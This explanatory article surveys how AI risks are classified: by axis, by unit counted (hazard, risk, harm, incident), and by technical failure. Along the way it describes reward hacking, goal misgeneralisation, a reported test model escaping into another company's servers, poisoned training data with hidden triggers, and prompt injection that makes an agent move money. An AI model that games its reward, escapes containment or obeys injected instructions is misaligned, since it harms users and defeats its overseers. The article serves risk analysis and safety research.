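# How AI risks are classified: cause, actor, intent, timing and harm

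## What an AI risk taxonomy is for

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm. It uses one or more questions about each risk. Each question is an axis (many writers say "dimension"), and each possible answer is a category. For example, "Who caused it?" is an axis, and "a human" and "an AI system" are two of its categories. In this usage, a risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity, and an incident is an event in which an AI system has contributed to harm.

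*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy T as a set of axes, T = {D₁, …, Dₙ}, where each axis is a set of at least two categories, Dᵢ = {Cᵢ₁, Cᵢ₂, …}. Every object must have exactly one category on every axis, so the categories of an axis must be mutually exclusive (no object fits two) and exhaustive (every object fits one). A scheme with three axes of three categories each has 27 possible cells, though many may be empty.

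Most AI risk schemes do not have exhaustive, mutually exclusive categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of risks from general-purpose AI, divides them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and states that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, a scam that works because a safety filter failed is both misuse and malfunction. This overlap hardly matters when the categories are used to organize a chapter, but it matters a great deal when they are used to count cases, because the same case can be counted twice.

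### Four jobs

The most obvious use of a taxonomy is to find risks. People in a design meeting think of the failures they have met before, and a list of categories reminds them of others. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a catalogue of AI risks based at MIT, suggest that companies use its 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, point out that organisations rely on taxonomies when they attack their own systems before launch, assess impacts or audit incidents, and that a taxonomy that doesn't suit the setting can leave risks "unnamed and untracked". To classify the risks of AI agents at work, they took 2,078 job tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios, and added 233 documented incidents and failures.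 Where a scenario did not fit an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, they made a new category or subcategory.

Of the resulting scenarios, 21.3% concern capability erosion, in which workers slowly lose their skills and their ability to check the agent. Incident databases would have shown little of this, since nobody files a report when a nurse's judgement begins to slip. The percentage is a weak forecast, because the model's prompt already listed human interaction as a place to look for problems. The 45 workers who reviewed a sample judged the scenarios plausible, but plausible scenarios may still be rare.

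A second use of a risk taxonomy is to assign legal duties. The European Union's AI Act divides applications into four classes, as Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. It bans some outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those for hiring and medical diagnosis, require documentation, human oversight and risk management. Makers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of spam filters have few or no duties. Categories also determine how quickly incidents must be reported. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Article 73 of the Act sets a deadline for notifying the authorities of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days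 otherwise. Lawyers will argue about the boundaries between categories where they affect deadlines or compliance costs.

Taxonomies also help people choose safeguards. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to assessing applications of language models, sensibly recommends splitting a category only when its parts call for different remedies. Under this rule, a taxonomy of voice-cloning fraud would separate clones made with a commercial service from clones made with a program on the fraudster's own computer, because only the service has a provider who can refuse the request. It would not separate clones of a daughter's voice from clones of a son's, because the defence is the same.

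*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), by Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar of the auditing firm Eticas, applies the same idea to testing. It separates the ways a model can leak personal data. In disclosure, someone enters personal data into a model's context and the model later reveals it to another party. In memorisation, the model repeats personal data from its training material. The firm's most severe rating begins at a 60% leak rate for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, because people whose data was in the training material did not know it was exposed. The worked example applies the disclosure scale to published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model leaked email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt held no example of leaking, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. An average over the three settings would have hidden this sharp rise. The three auditors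 conclude that a taxonomy nobody can turn into tests functions as a glossary. The criticism is fair, but the firm sells audits, and it keeps most of its thresholds private, so outsiders can check the method only on the worked example.

Safeguards also have taxonomies. An existing one sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) compared it with the measures organisations took after real incidents, and added four categories and nine subcategories for those that did not fit.

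The remaining use of a taxonomy is to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the design of the categories determines how far anyone can combine records across systems, countries and years. A scheme organised by technique and designed before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker in which a language model classifies 1,600 reported incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity. Its makers advise readers to treat the trends as indicative because they have not yet validated the classifications systematically. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that groups catalogued risks, incidents and governance documents under one set of headings. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery acknowledge that the tool gives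 each incident a single heading, although many belong under several.

Even with perfect categories, incident counts would be hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. When they searched one database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries represented two suicides, while the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances because a few covered many users at once.

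### Seventy-four lists

There is no agreed scheme for all this work. Slattery and colleagues found 74 documents that propose some classification of AI risks, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They sorted these risks into 24 subdomains. The average document covered 8 of them, with a range of 1 to 20, so a company that used an average list as its checklist would miss two thirds of the subdomains. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, a gap that matters now that companies run agents in large teams.

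The lists differ in how they are built as well as in length. Galdon Clavell and colleagues mention AIR 2024, with 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies, and a Chinese government framework that classifies risks by source. They describe IBM's AI Risk Atlas as organized by the stages of a system's life. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the same atlas as organized by where the risk originates, with headings for training data, inference (running a trained model), output, agents and "non-technical" risks. Both descriptions are partly right, but the "non-technical" heading fits neither.

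Documents also use the same word for different things. "Privacy" in one document refers to the risk that a model may leak personal details from its training data, and in another it refers to freedom from government surveillance. Two teams can therefore both tick the box marked privacy after doing entirely different work.

### Exhaustive and worthless

A taxonomy can cover every risk and still be useless, so coverage alone is not enough for choosing among the many schemes available. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. The scheme is exhaustive because every risk fits one of the two categories, but it brings "zero analytical benefit". It even meets the formal definition given above, with one axis and two mutually exclusive categories. It would group a voice fraud on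 the 7th with a market crash on the 11th without adding any information about either.

By their test, a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. The prime-number scheme fails because a risk's category is unrelated to anything else about it, including its cause, victims and remedy. The test works very well for taxonomies meant to help find risks or choose safeguards. It works less well for those meant for counting, since a consistent yearly count of deaths by type of system may be useful long before it helps anyone decide what to do.

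A taxonomy's usefulness also depends on who is using it. In an example from Nickerson and colleagues, a computer buyer who cares about processing power wants machines sorted by processor speed and memory, while a buyer who cares about everyday use wants them sorted by how they interact with people, for instance by how many programs they can run at once. Similarly, a regulator who suspected that trading programs misbehave at the end of the month would be right to sort incidents by date, though dividing them into prime-numbered and other days would still not help.

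### Eight cases

Eight constructed cases make the choice of axis easier to see. They are inventions, and short ones.

1. Hiring bias. A firm trains a model on skewed data, and the model ranks applicants from one group lower than others.
2. Voice fraud. A criminal clones a person's voice and uses it to rob that person's parent.
3. Chatbot dependence. A companion chatbot deepens a user's distress over a period of months.
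4. Trading crash. AI agents belonging to several firms interact, and prices collapse.
5. Test escape. A model under internal testing enters an outside company's computer systems.
6. Job loss. Many firms automate their entry-level work.
7. Poisoned data. Someone plants a file in a model's training data. The file creates a hidden trigger, which comes into use after release.
8. Water use. A data centre strains the local water supply.

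Several of these risks resemble events that have already been reported. Critch and Russell describe the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, reported that experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and got into the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mengesha and colleagues cite news reports of people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. Wrongful death lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards.

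We can sort the eight in two ways. One is by whether the trouble starts before or after deployment, the point when people other than the developer begin using the system. The other is by the kind of trouble, using the seven broad domains into which Slattery and colleagues group their 24 subdomains.

| Case | When the trouble starts | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | Before deployment | Discrimination and toxicity |
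| Voice fraud | After deployment | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Chatbot dependence | After deployment | Human-computer interaction |
| Trading crash | After deployment | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Test escape | Before deployment | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Job loss | After deployment | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| Poisoned data | Before deployment | Privacy and security |
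| Water use | Both | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |

No two of the eight cases have both the same timing and the same domain. Hiring bias, test escape and poisoned data all start before deployment, but each is in a different domain. The trading crash and test escape share a domain, which covers both agents that interact badly and systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, but the crash starts after deployment and the escape before it. Job loss and water use also share a domain but differ in timing.

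An engineer who runs checks before release would want risks classified by timing, because that groups together three of the cases they would handle. This would help an official in charge of employment or water very little, since they would look for job loss or water use by domain and might not care when either began. Some of the entries are also disputable. One could date chatbot dependence from the meeting where the company decided to reward long conversations, which would move the case from after deployment to before it, even though what happened to the user would be the same.

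## Choosing the unit: hazard, risk, harm or incident

The maker of a list has to decide what each entry stands for before sorting cases by timing or domain. The poisoned data case could be listed as a hazard (the trigger hidden in the model), a risk (the chance that someone will use the trigger), a harm (the money a victim loses) or an incident (the event in which the victim loses the money). Many lists use these words loosely, which makes their entries hard to count.

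### Hazard and risk

The usual definitions come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard, whether some event sets it off, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. The EU AI Act, in the July 2026 version reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines risk in almost the same words.

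Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of the firms with the poisoned model in customer service let it move customers' money. At each firm that does, there is a 25% chance that a thief tries the trigger in a given year, and staff catch half of the attempts. The yearly probability of a theft at a firm picked at random from all those using the model is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. If the firms stop the model from moving money, this risk disappears but the hazard remains, because the trigger is still in the model.

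The guide prescribes no formula for combining probability and severity. Many people multiply them, so that a 5% chance of losing £1 million becomes an expected loss of £50,000. A guaranteed loss of £50,000 a year gets the same score, though losing £1 million might bankrupt a small firm that could survive losing £50,000 every year.

ISO 31000, a standard on managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, as quoted by Chin (2025) in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. It defines a risk source as any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Neither definition mentions harm. Risk depends on somebody's objectives, so the same event can be a grave risk to one party and no risk to another.

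US securities rules require registered companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved disclosed before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as the news media or democratic processes. In one of these incidents, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. This harmed the outlets, but it is a risk to investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, only if it costs Alphabet money.

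### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Serious incidents are those that cause graver harm, such as a death.

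The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers have built from news reports and other sources, counts some near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD counts them as hazards. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. If a bank employee in the voice fraud case stepped in just before the parent transferred the money, the event would be an incident for the database and a hazard for the OECD. For a near harm, the database also requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually don't count a near harm.

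Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act's wording on rights is broader than the OECD's, which requires a *serious* violation. Hiring bias that breached EU equality law could therefore be a serious incident under the Act but only an incident under the OECD's definition.

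If a model escaped during testing and damaged another company's servers, that would be an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers harm from developing a system. The Act would probably not treat the escape as a serious incident, however much damage the model did. It excludes testing before a system reaches the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, but defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not.

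*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) borrows two units from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, computer security's public catalogue of software weaknesses. A known weakness in a web server's code is a vulnerability. When a server running that code exposes private data, the event is an exposure. A vulnerability is a hazard that someone can exploit, while a flaw is any defect in a system, exploitable or not. The hidden trigger in the poisoned model is a vulnerability, whereas the hiring model has a flaw that does damage without any attacker.

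McGregor, Paeth and Lam used this distinction to propose a second kind of entry for the AI Incident Database, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. At the time, the database had at least nine reports of Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had not recorded an incident because they were waiting for a known misidentification. They could have recorded one immediately by treating the system's existence as a harm to privacy. But the database requires that the harm depend on AI, and human guards might impose much the same harm without the system. Listing the reports as issues kept them visible without deciding whether the system's existence was an incident.

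### One case, four entries

Suppose that a thief uses the trigger in the poisoned model at three of the forty firms and takes money from 200 customers.

| Unit | Entry | Evidence needed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can move customers' money contains a hidden trigger | The planted file, or a test that sets off the trigger | 1 |
| Risk | Customers of the forty firms may lose money | An estimate of how likely a theft is and how much it would cost | 1 for each kind of loss |
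| Harm | Customers lost money | Account records | 200 |
| Incident | A thief used the trigger to take customers' money | Evidence that links the losses to the model | 1 or 3 |

Evidence of the hazard can exist before anyone has used the model, when removing the trigger does the most good. Evidence of the harm is easy to find but incomplete, because this theft looks like any other in a customer's account records. To record an incident, someone has to connect the losses to the model, and three firms investigating separately may never do so.

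The counts also depend on smaller decisions. An inspector who counted installations would find forty hazards, because every firm runs the same model. The risk entry would become two if the trigger could also release customers' private records. The incident count depends on whether the editor treats the thief's three thefts as one campaign or as separate incidents.

### Lists that mix units

Some lists of AI risks put "competitive dynamics" or "lack of transparency" beside "discrimination". Discrimination is a harm, since people lose jobs or loans because of it. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to release systems before their rivals do, makes many harms more likely. A lack of transparency makes harms harder to notice and prove. In ISO 31000's terms, these two conditions are risk sources.

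The hiring bias case could belong under all three headings. The developer may have rushed the model out to beat a competitor, and rejected applicants may have no way to learn why it ranked them low. Asking which of the three risks is most common makes little sense, because the rush and the lack of explanation are possible causes of the bias.

Slattery and colleagues state that their domain taxonomy "catalogs hazards and harms", and it has subdomains for both. This suits a checklist, since a company may want a reminder of both dangerous conditions and the damage they can cause. They still discarded 87 entries (5%) that did not fit their definition of a risk. One, headed "Governance - Regulation", did not explain how regulation was itself a risk. Another 136 entries gave too little information to be classified by cause.

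The mixture causes trouble when the same headings are used to sort incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that applies these domains to the database's records. The domains have no headings for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property, so a regulator could not use them to count deaths. The tool adds a separate scale for the severity of harm.

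### When many reports make one incident

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document and an incident is the editors' account of what happened. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for a specific event, ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and check whether the database already has a record of it. A second newspaper story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response goes into the existing record. Counting reports instead of incidents would mainly measure press interest. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports for each incident.

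Events with many victims are harder to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. The database has one entry for the scandal but separate entries for individual road accidents involving the same models of self-driving car, so a single crash can add as much to the total as a national scandal.

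Editors cannot write a record for every mistake a popular chatbot makes, so McGregor and colleagues proposed the "variant", an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. Its identifier is the original incident's number followed by the variant's. Using variants saves labour, but a total that omits them will understate how often a system fails. The editors' guide also allows an incident for a whole campaign, such as a run of political deepfakes, alongside incidents for individual events within it. This helps people find records, but anyone who adds them up may count the same deepfake twice.

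Merging databases requires further choices about what to count. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three collections into 9,001 incidents, counting a continuous episode and its later lawsuits and investigations as one incident. About two thirds of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories automatically. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such filters also let in stories about general patterns and potential vulnerabilities. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore first checked whether each of the monitor's records described actual harm. Merging errors can make the total too low, if records of separate incidents are joined, or too high, if duplicates are not.

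### Counts and rates

Even a perfect count of incidents must be divided by the number of opportunities for harm to give a rate. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that counts can't be interpreted without this step, because they also rise when people use AI more or report harm more readily. Self-driving cars have a usable denominator in miles driven, and aviation has had one for decades. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

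There is no public count of most uses of AI. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects. Employers do not have to disclose AI's role in screening, and vendors do not report how often their software is used. The number of lawsuits over biased hiring software is therefore a poor guide to how often such software discriminates.

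The choice of denominator also changes the rate of harm. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers three: every output the system generates, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which the system is active. Suppose ten patients come to harm in 1,000 encounters, during which the system makes 5,000 recommendations and generates 200,000 outputs. The rate is 1% per encounter, 0.2% per recommendation and 0.005% per output, and a vendor would probably prefer to report the last. None of these rates establishes that AI caused the harm. To find that out, the hospital would need to compare these patients with patients treated without it.

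The denominator of a rate has to match the unit being counted. In the poisoned data case, three thefts among forty firms give an incident rate of 7.5%. If the firms have 400,000 customers between them, 200 losses give a harm rate of 0.05%. The hazard is present at every firm, so its rate is 100%. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline.

### Choosing by purpose

The best unit is the one the list's user can act on. An engineer who checks models before release needs a list of hazards, because there may be no victims yet and the engineer can remove a hazard. If another company has to make the repair, the engineer should report a vulnerability and name the component that contains it. Someone dividing a safety budget needs a list of risks, since a long list of hazards doesn't show which ones deserve the money. A court awarding compensation needs to identify harms.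 Incidents suit investigators who want to learn how a chain of events went wrong, and companies with a legal duty to report them.

A database serving all of these people can give each unit its own column and link the entries, so that one trigger is linked to three thefts and those thefts to 200 losses. Some cases will still leave a column empty. Job loss has no obvious date or single company responsible, so a list of incidents would probably omit it even if many people lost work. Paeth and colleagues accept some harms to society as incidents, but find these the hardest to analyse and compare. Employment figures for young workers would show the harm, but would not separate AI from other causes.

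## Sorting by technical failure

Many taxonomies sort risks by what went wrong inside the system, because an engineer who finds a hazard wants to know which part to repair. In the hiring bias case, the fault may be in the training data. In the test escape, it may be in the goal the model learned or in the barriers around the test. Machine learning researchers created most early schemes of this kind, and the headings reflect problems they could work on.

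### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. It sorts accidents by where in the design process the problem arose, and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Some accidents happen because the designer gives the system the wrong objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. A robot scored only on cleaning may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). A robot rewarded for an office free of messes may disable its own vision so that it finds none (reward hacking). In other accidents, the designer can judge the behaviour correctly, but doing so often is impractical. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, but asking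 staff about every object would take all day, so it extrapolates from a few answers. The remaining accidents come from the learning process. The robot may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply behaviour it learned in the office to a factory floor where it is dangerous.

Side effects show how hard it can be to write a better objective. If a robot might break a vase while working in a room, a penalty for breaking the vase doesn't protect anything else there. A penalty on all change, such as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state and its starting state, would give the robot a reason to stop people from moving anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This comparison can fail when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing may then be the most destructive option.

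Researchers at DeepMind proposed a shorter scheme in 2018, with the headings specification, robustness and assurance. In a specification problem, the system's objective differs from what its designers wanted. In a robustness problem, the system breaks down under unusual conditions or attack. In an assurance problem, people cannot see what the system is doing or cannot correct it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University groups safety problems under the same headings. Unlike the other two, an assurance problem harms nobody until something else goes wrong, but it belongs in the scheme because it affects how long the other failures last.

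*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes searching models for hidden functions, such as one that makes a face recognition system open a building's door to anybody wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although those values are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider threats, such as cyberattacks on the people who run AI systems.

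These are headings for research programmes, so they group failures by the work needed to address them. The poisoned data case goes under monitoring because someone has to find the trigger, whereas an engineer sorting by cause would file it under corrupted training data. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the 2010 flash crash under robustness, on the grounds that the trading systems overreacted to unusual conditions and set off a feedback loop, though an economist might file it under market design.

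### Three failures that look alike

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* separates three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer writes to teach the system that task, and what the system does. Failures can occur between any two of these levels, and different failures may look the same to the person harmed.

Suppose a customer asks an automated travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon and ends up with a useless ticket. One possible reason is that the designers scored the assistant on price alone, so it found the cheapest ticket, which had a nineteen-hour stopover that made her miss her meeting. Because the assistant did exactly what its objective rewarded, more training would only make it better at finding such tickets. The designers have to change the objective, perhaps by including the arrival time or by having people rate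 a sample of bookings.

Now suppose that the objective is right and gives marks only for a suitable ticket to the city the customer named, but every customer in the training examples wanted to go to London. "Book the city the customer named" and "book London" earn the same marks throughout training, so the scores don't favour either goal. If the assistant learns the second goal and a customer asks for Lisbon, it fills in the payment form correctly but buys a ticket to London. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar assistant, which can book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination, and call this a "competent error". Rewriting the objective would achieve little, since it already gives this booking no marks. The developers need training examples with other destinations, and tests in which the two goals lead to different tickets.

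The assistant may also fail because it isn't capable enough. For example, it may misread the date when booking a trip to Lisbon and buy a ticket for the wrong month. Possible fixes are more data, a better model, a person who checks each booking, or not using the assistant.

If the objective would give the bad result a high score, the problem is usually the objective itself. If it wouldn't, the system has usually learned the wrong goal if it competently pursued something other than what the customer asked for, and otherwise it lacks competence. These last two failures are hard to tell apart from one booking, because a ticket to London could also be a slip. If twenty requests for twenty cities all end in London, the assistant has learned the wrong goal, while errors scattered at random suggest incompetence.

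The distinction matters more as systems improve, because greater ability reduces the danger from incompetence but can increase the danger from a wrong objective or goal, which the system gets better at pursuing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, builds this distinction into its own scheme by separating mistakes from misalignment. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Against mistakes, the paper recommends better capabilities, staged release, automatic checks on the system's actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Misalignment means the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and here the paper adds defences that treat the system like an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.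 "Knowingly" is defined so broadly that it covers even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, so people classifying real cases will often disagree about where this boundary falls.

Hiring bias blamed on "skewed data" can come from a wrong objective or from too little data. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. If a firm trained its model to copy the past choices of prejudiced managers, the objective is wrong, because more records of those choices would only make the model copy them more accurately. If the firm trained the model to predict how well people later did in the job, but had few records for one group, more records for that group would help. A taxonomy that classes both failures as "biased data" would lead some firms to collect more data when it wouldn't help.

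### Causes inferred from news reports

Developers can sometimes run these tests on their own systems, but outsiders usually can't. Aviation has long had mandatory incident reports with an analysis of causes, while researchers who study AI incidents mostly rely on press stories. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), designed for this situation. It has three linked lists: what the system was for, how it worked, and the technical causes of its failure. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, GMF is one of three schemes applied to the database's records. Another, from CSET, sorts the same incidents by harm.

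An annotator starts with the system's goal, which news stories nearly always include. If police arrested the wrong person after a face match, the goal is face recognition. The annotator then looks up the methods used in earlier incidents with the same goal and infers what this system probably used, such as a convolutional neural network (a common design for processing images). They infer a likely cause in the same way, such as too few faces of one skin colour in the training data. Each label is marked "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is a reasonable inference, and is linked to the passage that supports it.

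In their first trial, Pittaras and McGregor annotated 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked just over half of the labels as only potential, which reflects how rarely reporters see inside a system. Because a typical incident appears under nearly four causes, the shares of incidents under each cause add up to more than 100%. The procedure may also reinforce its own early judgments. If the first annotators blame biased data for most errors in face recognition, later annotators will find that explanation among the precedents and may repeat it.

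Generalisation failure is the most common known cause in the tallies on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, with 68 incidents. It is followed by unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and misinformation generation hazard (36). Some of these categories would not help an engineer much. Lack of transparency more often explains why nobody caught an error than why it happened, since an opaque system can still give the right answer. "Generalisation failure" could cover both the ticket to London and a self-driving car that brakes for a stop sign printed on a shirt, though the first may reflect a wrong goal and the second poor perception. The tallies also lean towards older products, with 37 incidents involving autonomous driving and 18 involving chatbots.

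### Where the fault sits

IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by where they originate. The version in *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) has four categories: training data (or "input"), inference, output and non-technical. Training data risks include data poisoning and unrepresentative data. Inference risks include prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the text the model receives to make it behave unexpectedly. Output risks include hallucinations and harmful code, and non-technical risks include job loss and poor documentation. Each risk is also tagged "traditional" if older AI already had it, "amplified" if generative AI makes it worse, or "specific" if it came with generative AI. Data poisoning is traditional, job loss is amplified and hallucination is specific.

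Sorting risks by location helps with safeguards because each safeguard is applied at a particular point in the system. A filter on incoming prompts may catch an injection, but it does not remove a poisoned file from the training data. IBM's related tools link risks to detectors and recommended actions. Bagehorn and colleagues report that companies use the atlas to decide which risks apply to a product and to document why the others do not.

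A risk's location in the atlas may still be a poor guide to its cause. The atlas lists "data bias" under training data and "decision bias" under output, and its definition of decision bias mentions biased data as a possible cause. The hiring model therefore falls under two entries, one for the cause and one for its effect. Deepfakes that imitate people without their consent also come under output, although the output of a convincing voice clone has no technical fault. The "agentic" category, which IBM added later, refers to a type of system rather than a location, so an injected instruction that makes an agent transfer money fits both agentic and inference. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also note that this ordering suits developers but makes it harder to map the atlas onto regulations, which are organised by kind of harm.

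### Teams of agents

When several agents share a task, the fault may lie in how they interact. Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 to describe such faults. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that expert annotators analysed 150 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did, and identified 14 failure modes in three classes. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The full collection holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

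*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) gives examples of each class. System design issues include agents that violate their assigned roles and teams with no rule for when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment covers poor coordination, as when one agent ignores another's input or restarts the conversation. The term does not refer here to an AI's goals differing from its developer's. Task verification failures are missing or faulty checks on the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* connects each class to a place where developers can add a check: the instructions to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for declaring the task complete.

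*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to its own agents and attributes 32.3% of failures to inter-agent misalignment, which leaves about two thirds for design and verification. The largest coordination problem it singles out, going ahead without asking for clarification, accounts for 6.8%, while ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%. These shares are a poor guide to which failures matter. Verification failures strongly predicted that a task would fail, but step repetition, a mode in the design class, was common whether or not the task succeeded. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. A developer who fixed the modes in order of frequency could therefore spend weeks on one that wasn't causing tasks to fail.

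Other researchers have had mixed results with this kind of coding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match MAST's modes to three failures in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents wore down a correct minority view, which is a communication breakdown. In another, later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, which is a verification failure. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which fitted no single mode.

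*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts failed collaborations into 16 themes across four stages. Its experts had a kappa of only 0.398 when judging whether agents had established the shared facts they needed. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models used as coders also disagreed about the cause of failures, even though they saw the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure. Part of the problem is that a team of agents often finishes without an error message, so the coder has no obvious place to start looking. MAST's kappa of 0.88 therefore measures agreement among its own annotators on its own traces, and other teams should measure agreement again before relying on the categories.

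*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even skilled individuals fail in a badly structured organisation. This argument is convincing for a team of agents with no rule for when to stop, but less so for an agent that doesn't ask for clarification, since a better model may just ask. MAST dates from 2025, and the proportions of each failure type have probably changed as models have improved.

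### Systems that do not work

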